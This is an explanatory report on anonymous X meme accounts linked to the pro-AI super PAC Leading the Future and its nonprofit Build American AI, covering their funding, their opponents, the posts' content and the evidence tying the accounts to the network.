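# The anonymous meme accounts linked to the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future

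## Who are Leading the Future and Build American AI, and who are their opponents?

On 3 June 2026, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online culture, and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI industry watchdog group, reported that two anonymous meme accounts on X were linked to the super PAC Leading the Future and its sister nonprofit, Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked critics of the industry with lewd and offensive memes, while "John Doomer" posed as an extreme opponent of AI. According to Johnston, their network had admitted by the next day that it paid an outside vendor that ran both accounts.

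The accounts are part of a much larger contest over who writes the rules for AI in the United States. AI companies, executives and investors on both sides gave more than $180m to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center itself wants much tighter limits on political money.

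### Some terms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may take money from individuals, corporations, labour unions and other committees (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign money, and it may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

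A dark-money group is a politically active nonprofit that does not have to name its donors publicly. The ones in this report are 501(c)(4) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" groups.

A sockpuppet account uses a false identity to hide who runs it or pays for it. Astroturfing is paid advocacy presented as the spontaneous views of ordinary people. The term plays on "grassroots" and comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. A false flag is an act that people stage to look like the work of their opponents.

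"Doomer" is a mostly mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, and in Washington it has become a term of attack. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, has argued that "propaganda money" bought a worldwide publicity campaign against AI. Fortune (2025) traced the money he meant largely to effective altruism, a movement of philosophers and wealthy donors, many of whom give high priority to preventing future catastrophes. Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, though a poll cannot show who, if anyone, paid to influence those views. His claim amounted to an accusation of astroturfing, and he made it seven months before Lorenz and Johnston made theirs.

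### Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its launch in late August 2025. In its press release, the group described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" that would back candidates with a pro-AI agenda and oppose the others (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). It also promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States (Fortune, 2025).

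Two political operatives, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run Leading the Future. Vlasto had been the main spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to a comment by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the newsletter Obsolete reprinted. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, which ran advertisements against any candidate who opposed crypto, or in favour of that candidate's rivals. Fairshake spent $40m to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, $10m against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2m against Representative Jamaal Bowman, and all three lost. Piper suspects that Fairshake had a larger effect on candidates it never attacked, who saw what had happened and kept quiet about crypto.

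The super PAC mostly funds other committees. It had bought no election advertising in its own name by early June 2026, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, a database from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. Its money goes chiefly to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Each had received $20m from it by early November. So the same donors could pay for an ad that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA" and for another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Koltai, who compared the two ads, points out that neither mentions AI.

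The network also includes a state-level committee, American Mission Florida, and in August 2026 it added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, for candidates who support data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online profile of the network, argues that moving money through so many bodies obscures where it came from. The super PACs' money can still be traced by looking up two or three filings, but the nonprofit's is harder to trace.

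### Money received and money promised

Published figures for Leading the Future's funding differ widely. For the end of 2025, one total is about two and a half times the other. This is mostly because the group announces one total for its whole network, while the FEC publishes what each committee has actually received.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the period from 15 August to the end of December 2025 and shows $50.1m in contributions. All but $100,000 of it came from one venture capital firm and one married couple:

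- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI (often shortened to a16z), gave $25m on 22 August. The filing attributes half to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.
- Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5m each on 12 September.
- Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000.

The line for small donors reads zero.

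The group told reporters that it and its affiliates had raised $125m in the second half of 2025 and held $70m in cash. It named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among its main donors, NOTUS (2026) reported. Conway's $500,000 appears in Citation Needed's list for the network but not in the lead committee's own filing, so it must have gone to an affiliate. Lonsdale, of the venture firm 8VC, is also missing from that filing, so whatever he gave or promised in 2025 went elsewhere in the network.

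The cash figure is the more interesting of the two announcements because it excludes pledges. Leading the Future had $39.3m at the end of the year. It had just given $5m each to Think Big and American Mission, which together raised less than $6m from other donors over the whole election cycle. If the group's $70m figure is accurate, roughly $15m or more must have been held outside these federal super PACs, most likely by Build American AI.

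Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50m, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Times and the Wall Street Journal, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". Andreessen and Horowitz did pay a second $25m in February.

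Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) compared the total of more than $140m that the network was announcing by April with the latest filings. The super PAC's own receipts were $75.5m, including bank interest, and hardly changed over the summer. Citation Needed's later tally shows $75.1m in contributions, consisting of the 2025 money and the second Andreessen Horowitz gift.

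| Date | What the network announced | What the super PAC reported | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125m raised, $70m in cash | $50.1m in contributions, $39.3m in cash | NOTUS; Leading the Future |
| Spring 2026 | More than $140m raised | $75.5m in receipts, $51.1m in cash | Axios; Transformer |
| Autumn 2026 | No new total | $75.1m in contributions ($80.8m with affiliated super PACs) | Citation Needed |

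Koltai, citing FEC records, says the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $125m. Koltai appears to have counted the venture firm's $50m twice, once under the firm's name and once under the founders'. The correct sum is $75m. It is a coincidence that the group's own figure is also $125m.

### Build American AI

Build American AI appeared in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) called it an "offshoot" of Leading the Future. The super PAC tries to change who sits in Congress, while Build American AI runs advertising and online campaigns about the issues. Its executive director is Nathan Leamer, who advised Ajit Pai when Pai was chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, according to Leamer's author page at The Daily Wire.

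Its first large effort was a $10m campaign in November 2025 for a uniform national AI policy. The campaign included television, digital and social media advertising and a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. Leamer spoke of "broad public demand for congressional action" in a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). Three months later, the group said it had 500,000 supporters (Axios, *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026).

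Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements that asked people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. That is about a dollar per name. Transformer accepts that many of the people on the list are real, so the campaign was milder than astroturfing in the strict sense. But the group described the list as grassroots support, and typing an email address into a web form is weak evidence of a movement.

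By the end of August 2026 Build American AI had about $50m in cash and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future's filing for 2025 shows one donation to the nonprofit, of $500,000. By early November 2026 the super PAC had paid out about $52m in total, of which $43m went to the two party-facing super PACs and the Florida committee. It could therefore have given Build American AI at most about $9m, less than a fifth of what the nonprofit held in August. Most of the nonprofit's money must have come from donors whom the public cannot identify. OpenAI says it is not one of them.

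The super PAC's disclosures don't contain much information about the online work either. It spent only $539,000 on operating costs in 2025, which went to a compliance firm, a law firm, a pollster and a Nevada consultancy, Prusik Partners, which received about $386,000. The stated purposes include management consulting, legal fees and website services, but none mentions social media or influencers.

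### One federal rule in place of fifty

Both groups want Congress to adopt a single national framework for AI that would override, or preempt, state laws. Moffatt and Vlasto say they will support candidates who favour a framework that creates American jobs and protects "the safety of users, families, and communities". They warn that without one, the country will get a "patchwork of regulation".

There is a serious argument for a single federal standard. A developer offers the same model in every state. If the states write conflicting rules, it has to track them all or build to the strictest, which a start-up can afford less easily than a company with a large legal department. One big state may then end up setting the rules for the whole country, including tens of millions of people who have no vote there. The Senate Commerce Committee wrote in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI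 Race* (2025) that "a single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for everyone. It also warned that the United States may lose its lead to China if Congress does not act. Trump also called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes that November.

By the spring of 2026, Transformer found, neither Build American AI nor its affiliates had given any concrete details of what the federal standard would contain, though they had supported efforts to overturn existing state laws. Apart from the privacy policy, the only reference to regulation Transformer could find on Build American AI's website was a template letter for asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Many of the network's opponents also want federal rules, but stricter ones. The main disagreement is over how much a federal law should require, and whether state laws should be overturned before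 one is in place.

### The opponents

Leading the Future's main rival is Public First, a network launched some months later to counter it. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded the network. It argues for safety regulation and for transparency from AI companies.

Public First also divides its election work by party. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both. The organization at the top of the network, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors as Leading the Future, a super PAC, does. Carson said in April 2026 that the nonprofit had more than $50m in cash. Its only disclosed donor then was Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, which had given $20m. Anthropic's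 total has since reached $40m, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1m to the super PAC side of the network.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its corporate money must not go to elections. Public First Action has nevertheless passed about $24m to its three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers everything it gave, that $24m came from other donors, and Public First Action does not have to name them. Even so, a large gift that pays for a group's lobbying frees other gifts for its campaigns. Transformer also noted that it was odd for the group to say it is fighting "Big Tech" when its one known backer was a company worth $380bn.

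Some of OpenAI's own staff oppose Leading the Future too. In July 2026, Stan reports, they pledged a combined sum of over $200,000 to another rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Encode is a smaller organization that advocates on AI policy. Calvin, its general counsel, has publicly criticized Leading the Future and argues that the super PAC's structure closely resembles Fairshake's.

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, became the best-known person in the contest. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill to regulate AI, then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first named target, according to Particle.news' *AI Spending War Escalates as Tech-Backed Super PAC Launches $10 Million Drive*. The two networks together spent $21.3m for and against him before he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

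### The two reporters

Lorenz publishes User Mag, a newsletter about technology and online culture with more than 40,000 subscribers. She had come across Build American AI before she found the meme accounts. In May 2026 she reported for WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers up to $5,000 for a video about the threat from Chinese AI. She knew about the campaign because someone had offered her money to join it, which gave her first-hand evidence but also made her a minor participant in the story she was reporting.

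Johnston is a campaigner who does investigations. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and says one of its aims is to "counter corporate propaganda". OpenAI is among the companies it criticises. He previously worked at the Humane League, an animal welfare group, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, according to his profile on the funding site Manifund. He had been publishing about Leading the Future's online operations for weeks before June.

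Johnston has also covered a similar case. His January 2026 article in the Midas Project's publication, Model Republic, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), described the similar wording that more than a dozen conservative influencers had used against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording can suggest coordination, but it does not show who, if anyone, paid for the posts. The case for linking the meme accounts to Leading the Future therefore depends on what other evidence Johnston and Lorenz had.

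The Midas Project says it takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors, and no money from those companies' leaders. If it follows this rule, neither Anthropic nor Amodei can be paying for its work on a rival's allies. The rule still allows donations from foundations and private donors with strong views about the dangers of AI, and there is no readily available list of donors to either the Midas Project or Model Republic. In the organisation's early days, Johnston told a prospective supporter on Manifund that it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough to last roughly a year.

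## What did the two accounts post, and whom did they attack?

### "Doomers are dumb"

The account's name stated its whole argument, and some of its memes were lewd. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, describes other memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines in jokes about the AI industry's critics. It also mentions personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates who pushed for stronger oversight, but doesn't name them.

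The newsletter treats the accounts as one network and doesn't specify which of them posted the Down syndrome memes. "Doomers are dumb" is much more likely, since it existed to mock critics, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one. The memes may also have targeted politicians. The Tech Oversight Project suggests asking candidates why they would accept support from a group that uses such pictures "to mock your colleagues". If that wording is exact, at least one of the memes ridiculed an elected official.

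Memes like these make no claim about AI that anyone could check or answer. The comparison works as an insult only if the reader already looks down on disabled people, so it also insults the people in the pictures, who had no part in the dispute. Leading the Future's public statements, by contrast, are about jobs and the safety of families, and it is hard to imagine the group running the memes as advertisements under its own name.

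### "John Doomer"

Lorenz and Johnston described five kinds of post from the second account, @JonathanDoomer, in a passage that Obsolete reprinted.

In the most menacing post, one of the accounts responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". American gun owners hang signs with this phrase on gates and porches, usually beside a picture of a weapon, to warn that they will shoot intruders rather than wait for the police. It is unclear from the reported wording whether the intruder in this case would be a machine, a company or a person.

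Another post compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar that "murders insects" and wears their body parts as armour. This description resembles Hawaii's "bone collector" caterpillar, which lives in spiders' webs and covers its case with the remains of dead insects. The post presumably meant that Altman destroys others and uses what is left of them to protect himself.

"John Doomer" called supporters of AI "assimilated" and "organic drone[s]". The vocabulary seems to come from *Star Trek*, in which the Borg, a race of cyborgs, absorb other species into a collective mind and turn them into drones. Real critics of AI often accuse its supporters of greed or recklessness, but "John Doomer" implied that they were no longer fully human.

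"John Doomer" also claimed that an apocalypse caused by AI was less than 12 months away. Lorenz and Johnston published in early June 2026, so his deadline will have passed by June 2027 at the latest. Some serious people also expect a catastrophe soon, but they rarely sound so certain or give so short a deadline. Obsolete quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic later in 2026, as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A real campaigner would lose credibility if the 12-month prediction failed, but "John Doomer" is invented, so the embarrassment would fall on the people he claims to agree with.

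Finally, he boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems of data centres. Lint can clog a filter, but companies mostly don't keep their data centres at their headquarters, so the lint would have ended up in a mailroom. This reads like a joke about an activist too foolish to be dangerous, which is odd given the rifle.

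### How the accounts complemented each other

The AI industry's actual opponents are often hard to ridicule. It is much easier, for example, to make a funny meme about a man who fights data centres with lint than about safety plans and incident reporting, which were the subject of much of the argument over Alex Bores's RAISE Act.

One account called doomers fools, and the other posed as a foolish doomer. This is a version of the straw man, in which someone answers a weak argument that the other side never made. Readers can usually check whether an opponent made the argument attributed to him, but here the opponent had his own account and appeared to be speaking for himself.

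The accounts could discredit opponents of AI even among people who saw only one of them. "John Doomer" might lead viewers to conclude that these opponents are cranks, or violent, and "Doomers are dumb" stated the same conclusion as a slogan. It is less clear that anyone designed the accounts as a pair, though according to Johnston the same vendor was producing both.

All this assumes that some readers took "John Doomer" for a real person. The network said it was satire, and the name does sound like a joke. But Poe's law, an internet adage, holds that without a clear signal from the author, some readers will always mistake a parody of extreme views for the real thing. That is especially likely on X, where a post can reach people who have never looked at the profile behind it. Some real opponents of AI also expect the end of the world, so readers couldn't conclude that "John Doomer" was fake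 just because he sounded extreme.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on a Friday morning in April 2026, about two weeks after the rifle post, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. He then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to the criminal complaint cited in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, later that day on suspicion of attempted murder, arson and other offences. Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's local office, called the attack "planned, targeted, and extremely serious", and said evidence suggested an intention to kill Altman. Attack of the Fanboy, which reported Cobo's remarks, also quoted from the suspect's manifesto, "Your Last Warning". The manifesto told Altman that if he lived, he should treat his survival as a divine sign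 to redeem himself.

A second incident followed two days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* reports that a camera recorded the licence plate of a fleeing car, and that police detained two people in their twenties, seized three firearms and booked the pair for negligent discharge. Nobody was hurt in either incident. The charge, which means firing a gun recklessly, doesn't establish a motive, although the headline attributes both attacks to opposition to OpenAI. The evidence of hostility to AI is far stronger for the firebomb attack.

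No evidence found so far connects "John Doomer" to either incident. The rifle post came first, but people were posting so much about AI that spring that the timing alone is very weak evidence of influence. What reporters have learned about Moreno-Gama's online activity also suggests other influences. Dee reports in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord and Instagram, after a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He was active on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a loose network of activists who want a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI development, and he had published a "eulogy for humanity" on Substack. All of this was on platforms other than X, where "John Doomer" posted. The eulogy also suggests that he had probably been thinking about the subject for longer than two weeks.

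PauseAI's server was open to the public, so his membership is also poor evidence about the movement. It shows that he sought out people who shared his fears, but not that any of them encouraged him to attack anyone.

### The argument about rhetoric

Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and young child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and asked the public to make the debate less heated. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asked who had made it so heated.

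Lorenz and Johnston reported that various people associated with Leading the Future blamed the inflammatory language of AI's critics. Acutus, a site that published AI-written articles under the names of invented journalists, accused PauseAI of "anti-technology extremism" after the firebombing, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. PauseAI is not a neutral source here because it was defending itself.

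Build American AI's director, Leamer, had made a similar complaint a few days earlier about a different attack. Three days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, and left a note reading "no data centers". The city had approved a data center in his district. In The Daily Wire, Leamer called the shooting an assault on the democratic process and said that public hearings were the proper place to discuss energy, water and land use. He wrote that "those fostering public panic" had to decide whether they were leading "a revolution or a performance", and that if it was a performance, it had to end.

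By then the rifle post had been up for more than a week. "John Doomer" was a clear case of public panic as performance, and according to Johnston, Leamer's own network later admitted paying the vendor behind it. That doesn't show that Leamer knew about the account when he wrote, but it does make his complaint awkward for the network.

The complaint is worth considering, because someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone within months may come to see violence as self-defence, and that step becomes easier the nearer and more certain the danger seems. Critics therefore have reason to word their warnings carefully and make clear that they reject violence, but not to stop warning about dangers they believe in. Most people who hear such warnings never attack anyone, and KRDO described the attackers as a fringe of the opposition to AI.

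Technology executives had issued stark warnings too, KRDO noted. Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sociologist Doug McAdam told the station that people don't understand AI and are "just diffusely afraid of" it. If McAdam is right, much of the fear has no single source. The Indianapolis note objected to data centres, which people oppose for many local reasons, so that shooting is weak evidence against those who warn of extinction.

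The complaint that heated language helps cause violence applies especially to "John Doomer." He predicted the apocalypse within a year, described his opponents as drones, singled out Altman as a killer and posted a gun. If language like this does help cause violence, the vendor was adding to the danger while people around the super PAC warned of it; if it doesn't, they had little basis for blaming the critics. The defense that readers knew "John Doomer" was a joke is least convincing for the readers one would worry about most.

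### Were the posts "false-flag calls for violence"?

The Tech Oversight Project used this phrase in its headline, and it makes two separate claims about the posts.

"Calls for violence" is too strong a description of most of the posts. The caterpillar post is vicious about Altman, but as reported it doesn't ask anyone to do anything to him. Calling people drones is dehumanising, which is common in propaganda that does lead to violence, but it is not a request for violence. The 12-month prediction is a claim about the future. The lint post describes an attempt at sabotage that had no chance of working.

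The picture of a rifle and the phrase about doing without the police amount to a threat of some kind, and a reader could reasonably take them to mean that it was time to settle the matter with weapons. But the post as described includes no target, time or instruction. American courts treat speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and this post would almost certainly not meet that test. In ordinary English one might call it a hint at violence, but Obsolete's phrase, "violent rhetoric", fits better.

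"False flag" is more accurate. The account posed as an opponent of the industry while a vendor paid by the industry's allies ran it, and its posts made the industry's opponents look dangerous. The main doubt is whether the posts were meant to fool the audience, as in a false flag, or to be recognized as jokes, as in satire. The lint and the caterpillar would suit either purpose. The rifle post is harder to explain as satire because there isn't much of a joke in it.

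## What tied the accounts to the super PAC, and what did it admit?

Lorenz and Johnston linked the accounts to a company called Memelord, Memelord to Build American AI, and Build American AI to Leading the Future. On 3 June, the day they published, Johnston called the evidence circumstantial. Within about a day, the network issued a statement that was stronger evidence of the connection.

### Memelord

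Jason Levin runs Memelord Technologies, which sells a meme-generation service, and had supplied a meme to at least one political campaign before. Hell Gate's *Why Did Andrew Cuomo's Campaign Post Content from a Memelord* describes how his meme ended up on social media during Cuomo's run for mayor of New York. By Levin's account, someone referred him to the campaign, and the following week he texted the meme to a person there, who replied "Hahahah sick."

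Levin has posted that he voted for Trump, but he was evidently willing to help Cuomo, a Democrat. The episode also shows that a deal of this kind may leave little evidence for a reporter to find, because a text message was enough to get the picture from its maker to the people who posted it.

### How strong was each link on 3 June?

Levin made the Cuomo meme, but the campaign posted it, so the maker of a meme does not necessarily run the account it appears on. Memelord also sells its tools, so a customer could post a meme made with them on an anonymous account that the company has nothing to do with. Showing that Memelord ran "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" would require evidence of who controlled the accounts, not only of who made the pictures.

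The link between Memelord and Build American AI could have had a more innocent explanation. Even if the two did business, the nonprofit may not have bought these particular accounts. It might have hired Memelord for ordinary graphics, while Levin or someone on his staff ran the accounts for fun or to advertise what the company could do. There could also have been a go-between. According to the WIRED article that Obsolete quotes, Build American AI ran its influencer campaign through a marketing agency, SM4, and such an agency can hire subcontractors whom the client never meets.

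Build American AI's link to Leading the Future was by far the strongest, and it didn't depend on the meme accounts. Transformer describes the nonprofit as funded by the super PAC, whose leaders had been publicising the nonprofit's list of supporters.

The two groups' leaders also had professional ties. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was already executive director of the Digital First Project, a technology policy group. The group appears in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, an investigation of a nonprofit set up by the political consultancy Targeted Victory. Zac Moffatt, one of the two men who run Leading the Future, founded Targeted Victory.

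The money ties the accounts to the super PAC less strongly than the people do, because most of Build American AI's funds must have come from other donors. Even if the nonprofit paid for the accounts, the money may not have come from the Brockmans or Andreessen Horowitz.

As of 3 June, the relationship between the two political groups was well documented, but their connection to whoever was posting was less certain. A careful reader could have thought the story probably true and still wanted more evidence about the vendor.

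### Who followed the accounts, and who boosted them?

The Tech Oversight Project says almost everyone amplifying the content was affiliated with Leading the Future. The affiliates it names are Josh Vlasto, who runs the super PAC with Moffatt, and Jason Kwon, a senior executive at OpenAI.

Kwon reportedly followed the accounts, but it is less certain that he boosted them. The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter says he did, while Brad Carson, who co-founded the rival network Public First, says that Kwon followed them. Both could be true, since people often repost accounts they follow, but Carson made the milder claim even though he had every reason to make the most damaging one he could support. The newsletter also calls Kwon OpenAI's chief operating officer, though he is generally known as its chief strategy officer. The error is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the newsletter for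 details about him.

A follow proves very little, since it takes one click and X recommends accounts to people who follow similar ones. Someone who works in AI policy might follow "Doomers are dumb" because he found it funny and "John Doomer" to see what the other side was posting, without knowing who was behind either account.

A pattern of boosting is better evidence, especially if nearly everyone who shares a new or obscure account's posts is connected to one organisation. But they may have found the account through each other. People who work for a pro-AI super PAC are a natural audience for jokes about the industry's critics, and they tend to follow one another, so one repost can lead to others. "Almost exclusively" would be stronger evidence with a count of who shared what and a comparison to similar accounts that nobody paid for.

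The description of Kwon as an affiliate of Leading the Future also assumes a link that OpenAI disputes, as the company says it has no corporate affiliation with the super PAC. Apart from Kwon, Vlasto is the only affiliate the newsletter names.

Vlasto's case is more serious because he helps run the organisation. If he shared the posts, he had seen at least some of them and thought they deserved a larger audience. He may not have known that his own network was paying for them, but sharing them would make it harder to argue that the accounts were a vendor's private project that nobody at the top had noticed.

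### The statement

Leading the Future would not comment for the original report, but by 4 June the network had responded with a statement that Johnston and Lorenz read as an admission that it had paid a vendor to run the accounts. The network said in its defence that the accounts were satire and not core to its strategy.

Johnston and Lorenz had an interest in reading the statement this way, since it vindicated them, but the defence does suggest that they were right. A group with no connection to two anonymous accounts would normally say so, and would have no reason to explain how the accounts fitted into its strategy. Leading the Future had issued a denial a few weeks earlier, when Johnston linked it to a site that published AI-written articles. It replied that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the engagement.

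The admission does most to strengthen the link between the vendor and the network, which had been the easiest to doubt. It makes the accounts very unlikely to have been a hobby or an advertisement for the vendor's own business. It also supports Lorenz and Johnston's tracing, which had pointed to a paid contractor before the network acknowledged one. Neither Levin nor Memelord appears to have replied publicly.

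But a client that pays a vendor may not have approved a particular account or directed its posts. It might pay a monthly fee for "social media content" without ever asking what it was getting, or agree to a parody account and leave the jokes to the contractor. It might also ask for a particular joke on a particular day.

As Johnston describes it, the network admitted the payment. Approval also seems likely, because the network called the accounts satire, which is a claim about their purpose, and because Vlasto reportedly shared the posts. Still, someone could have chosen that word after first seeing the accounts on 3 June. There is no public evidence that anyone at Leading the Future or Build American AI wrote, requested or approved the rifle picture or any other specific post.

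The Tech Oversight Project blurred these distinctions. In its headline, it wrote that Leading the Future was "funding" the posts, but in the text it described accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The text is close to what Lorenz and Johnston could show when they published. The headline is a reasonable description of where the money came from if the whole network is counted as Leading the Future, but it could lead readers to think that the group ordered the posts.

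It is also unclear which organisation paid. If the super PAC hired Memelord directly in 2026, its federal filings should list the company. If it paid through an agency, Memelord's name would not appear, because a committee generally reports the agency it pays and not the agency's subcontractors. Build American AI discloses much less. Its annual tax return has to name only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, and two meme accounts may well have cost less than that.

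### Was it satire?

In response to the network's defence, Johnston said that many commenters took the posts as real and that it had taken digging to find out who was behind them.

The first answer is weaker than it looks because, given Poe's law, a commenter's confusion doesn't show what the author intended. The answer would be stronger if the vendor had seen people taking "John Doomer" seriously and had carried on without correcting them, which is plausible if the vendor was reading the replies.

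Johnston's second answer is better. A reader who mistakes an article in *The Onion* for news can find out within a minute that it comes from a humour publication. A suspicious reader of "John Doomer" could perhaps have guessed that the account was a joke, but not that allies of the AI industry were paying for it. The funding changes the joke, because a lobby that invents an excessive activist is doing something quite different from an activist who makes fun of his own movement's excesses.

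The secrecy doesn't establish a motive, however. The network might have hidden its role because it wanted people to believe in "John Doomer", or because it liked the memes but knew they were too crude to put its name on. The second explanation fits "Doomers are dumb" rather well, since that account's side was obvious and the deception was only about who was paying. Calling the account satire doesn't answer the complaint that it presented paid mockery as the view of an anonymous person on the internet.

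The claim that the accounts were not core to the strategy is easy to believe, given how much the network was spending on elections. But the network could be responsible for the accounts even if they mattered little to its strategy. The report that one of the super PAC's two leaders was helping to spread the posts also casts some doubt on the claim.

### Did anyone confirm who paid?

Johnston returned to the subject in a video on 14 October 2026. A trade site that covered the video wrote that nobody had confirmed who paid for the accounts.

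If Johnston and Lorenz read the June statement correctly, the network had confirmed four months earlier that it was the payer, so this claim is wrong in the ordinary sense. It is defensible only in the narrower sense that no published invoice or contract shows which body within the network paid, or how much.

In September, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page that asks politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, still said that watchdogs and journalists had caught the group "allegedly" running "Jonathan Doomer". The page applies that word to everything on its list of the group's propaganda, including the payments to influencers, so it was probably a general legal precaution rather than a judgement about this account. QuitGPT was much less cautious about motive, writing that the purpose was "to frame activists and call for political violence", which goes well beyond an admission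 that the network had paid a vendor.

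## How closely is OpenAI connected to the super PAC?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future about a third of its money. OpenAI says it has no part in the super PAC, but the company's critics say the group acts for it under another name.

The argument often conflates four claims: that OpenAI funds the group, that it directs the group, that its leaders could stop the group, and that Washington sees the group as speaking for OpenAI. Decent evidence supports the last claim. No public record shows that OpenAI has funded or directed the group, although the head of Build American AI has described the company as a funder. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's leaders could have stopped the group.

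### OpenAI's denials

OpenAI made its fullest statement in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a post dated 1 June, two days before Lorenz and Johnston published. The company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it had no employee-funded political committee. It said its staff were free to donate and to advise campaigns, but spoke only for themselves when they did. It also said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company", and that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations".

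The company also wrote that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and should "not use tactics like astroturfing". This came too early to be a reply to the article, although it looks like a comment on the meme accounts. Reporters usually ask for comment before they publish, so people in the network may have known about the article by 1 June, but there is no sign that OpenAI did.

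OpenAI had other reasons to write the post. WIRED had reported in May on Build American AI's offers to influencers, and the company's staff were unhappy. At a tense meeting that month, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer.

OpenAI had already issued narrower denials, which Obsolete reprinted. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In a statement to the New York Times, OpenAI described itself and the super PAC as separate entities and pointed to its work on safety systems and its proposals for protecting children.

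Lehane went further in a CNN interview carried by KION, a Californian television station. He said that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, so it did not give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The June post covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns but doesn't mention 501(c)(4)s. That omission matters because a company that wanted to support the network in secret would give to Build American AI, which is a 501(c)(4).

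### Who helped to set it up?

Brockman was a founder as well as a donor. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* listed him among those who launched the network in August 2025, alongside Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity, Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in "initial conversations" earlier that year about the need for industry-friendly policies.

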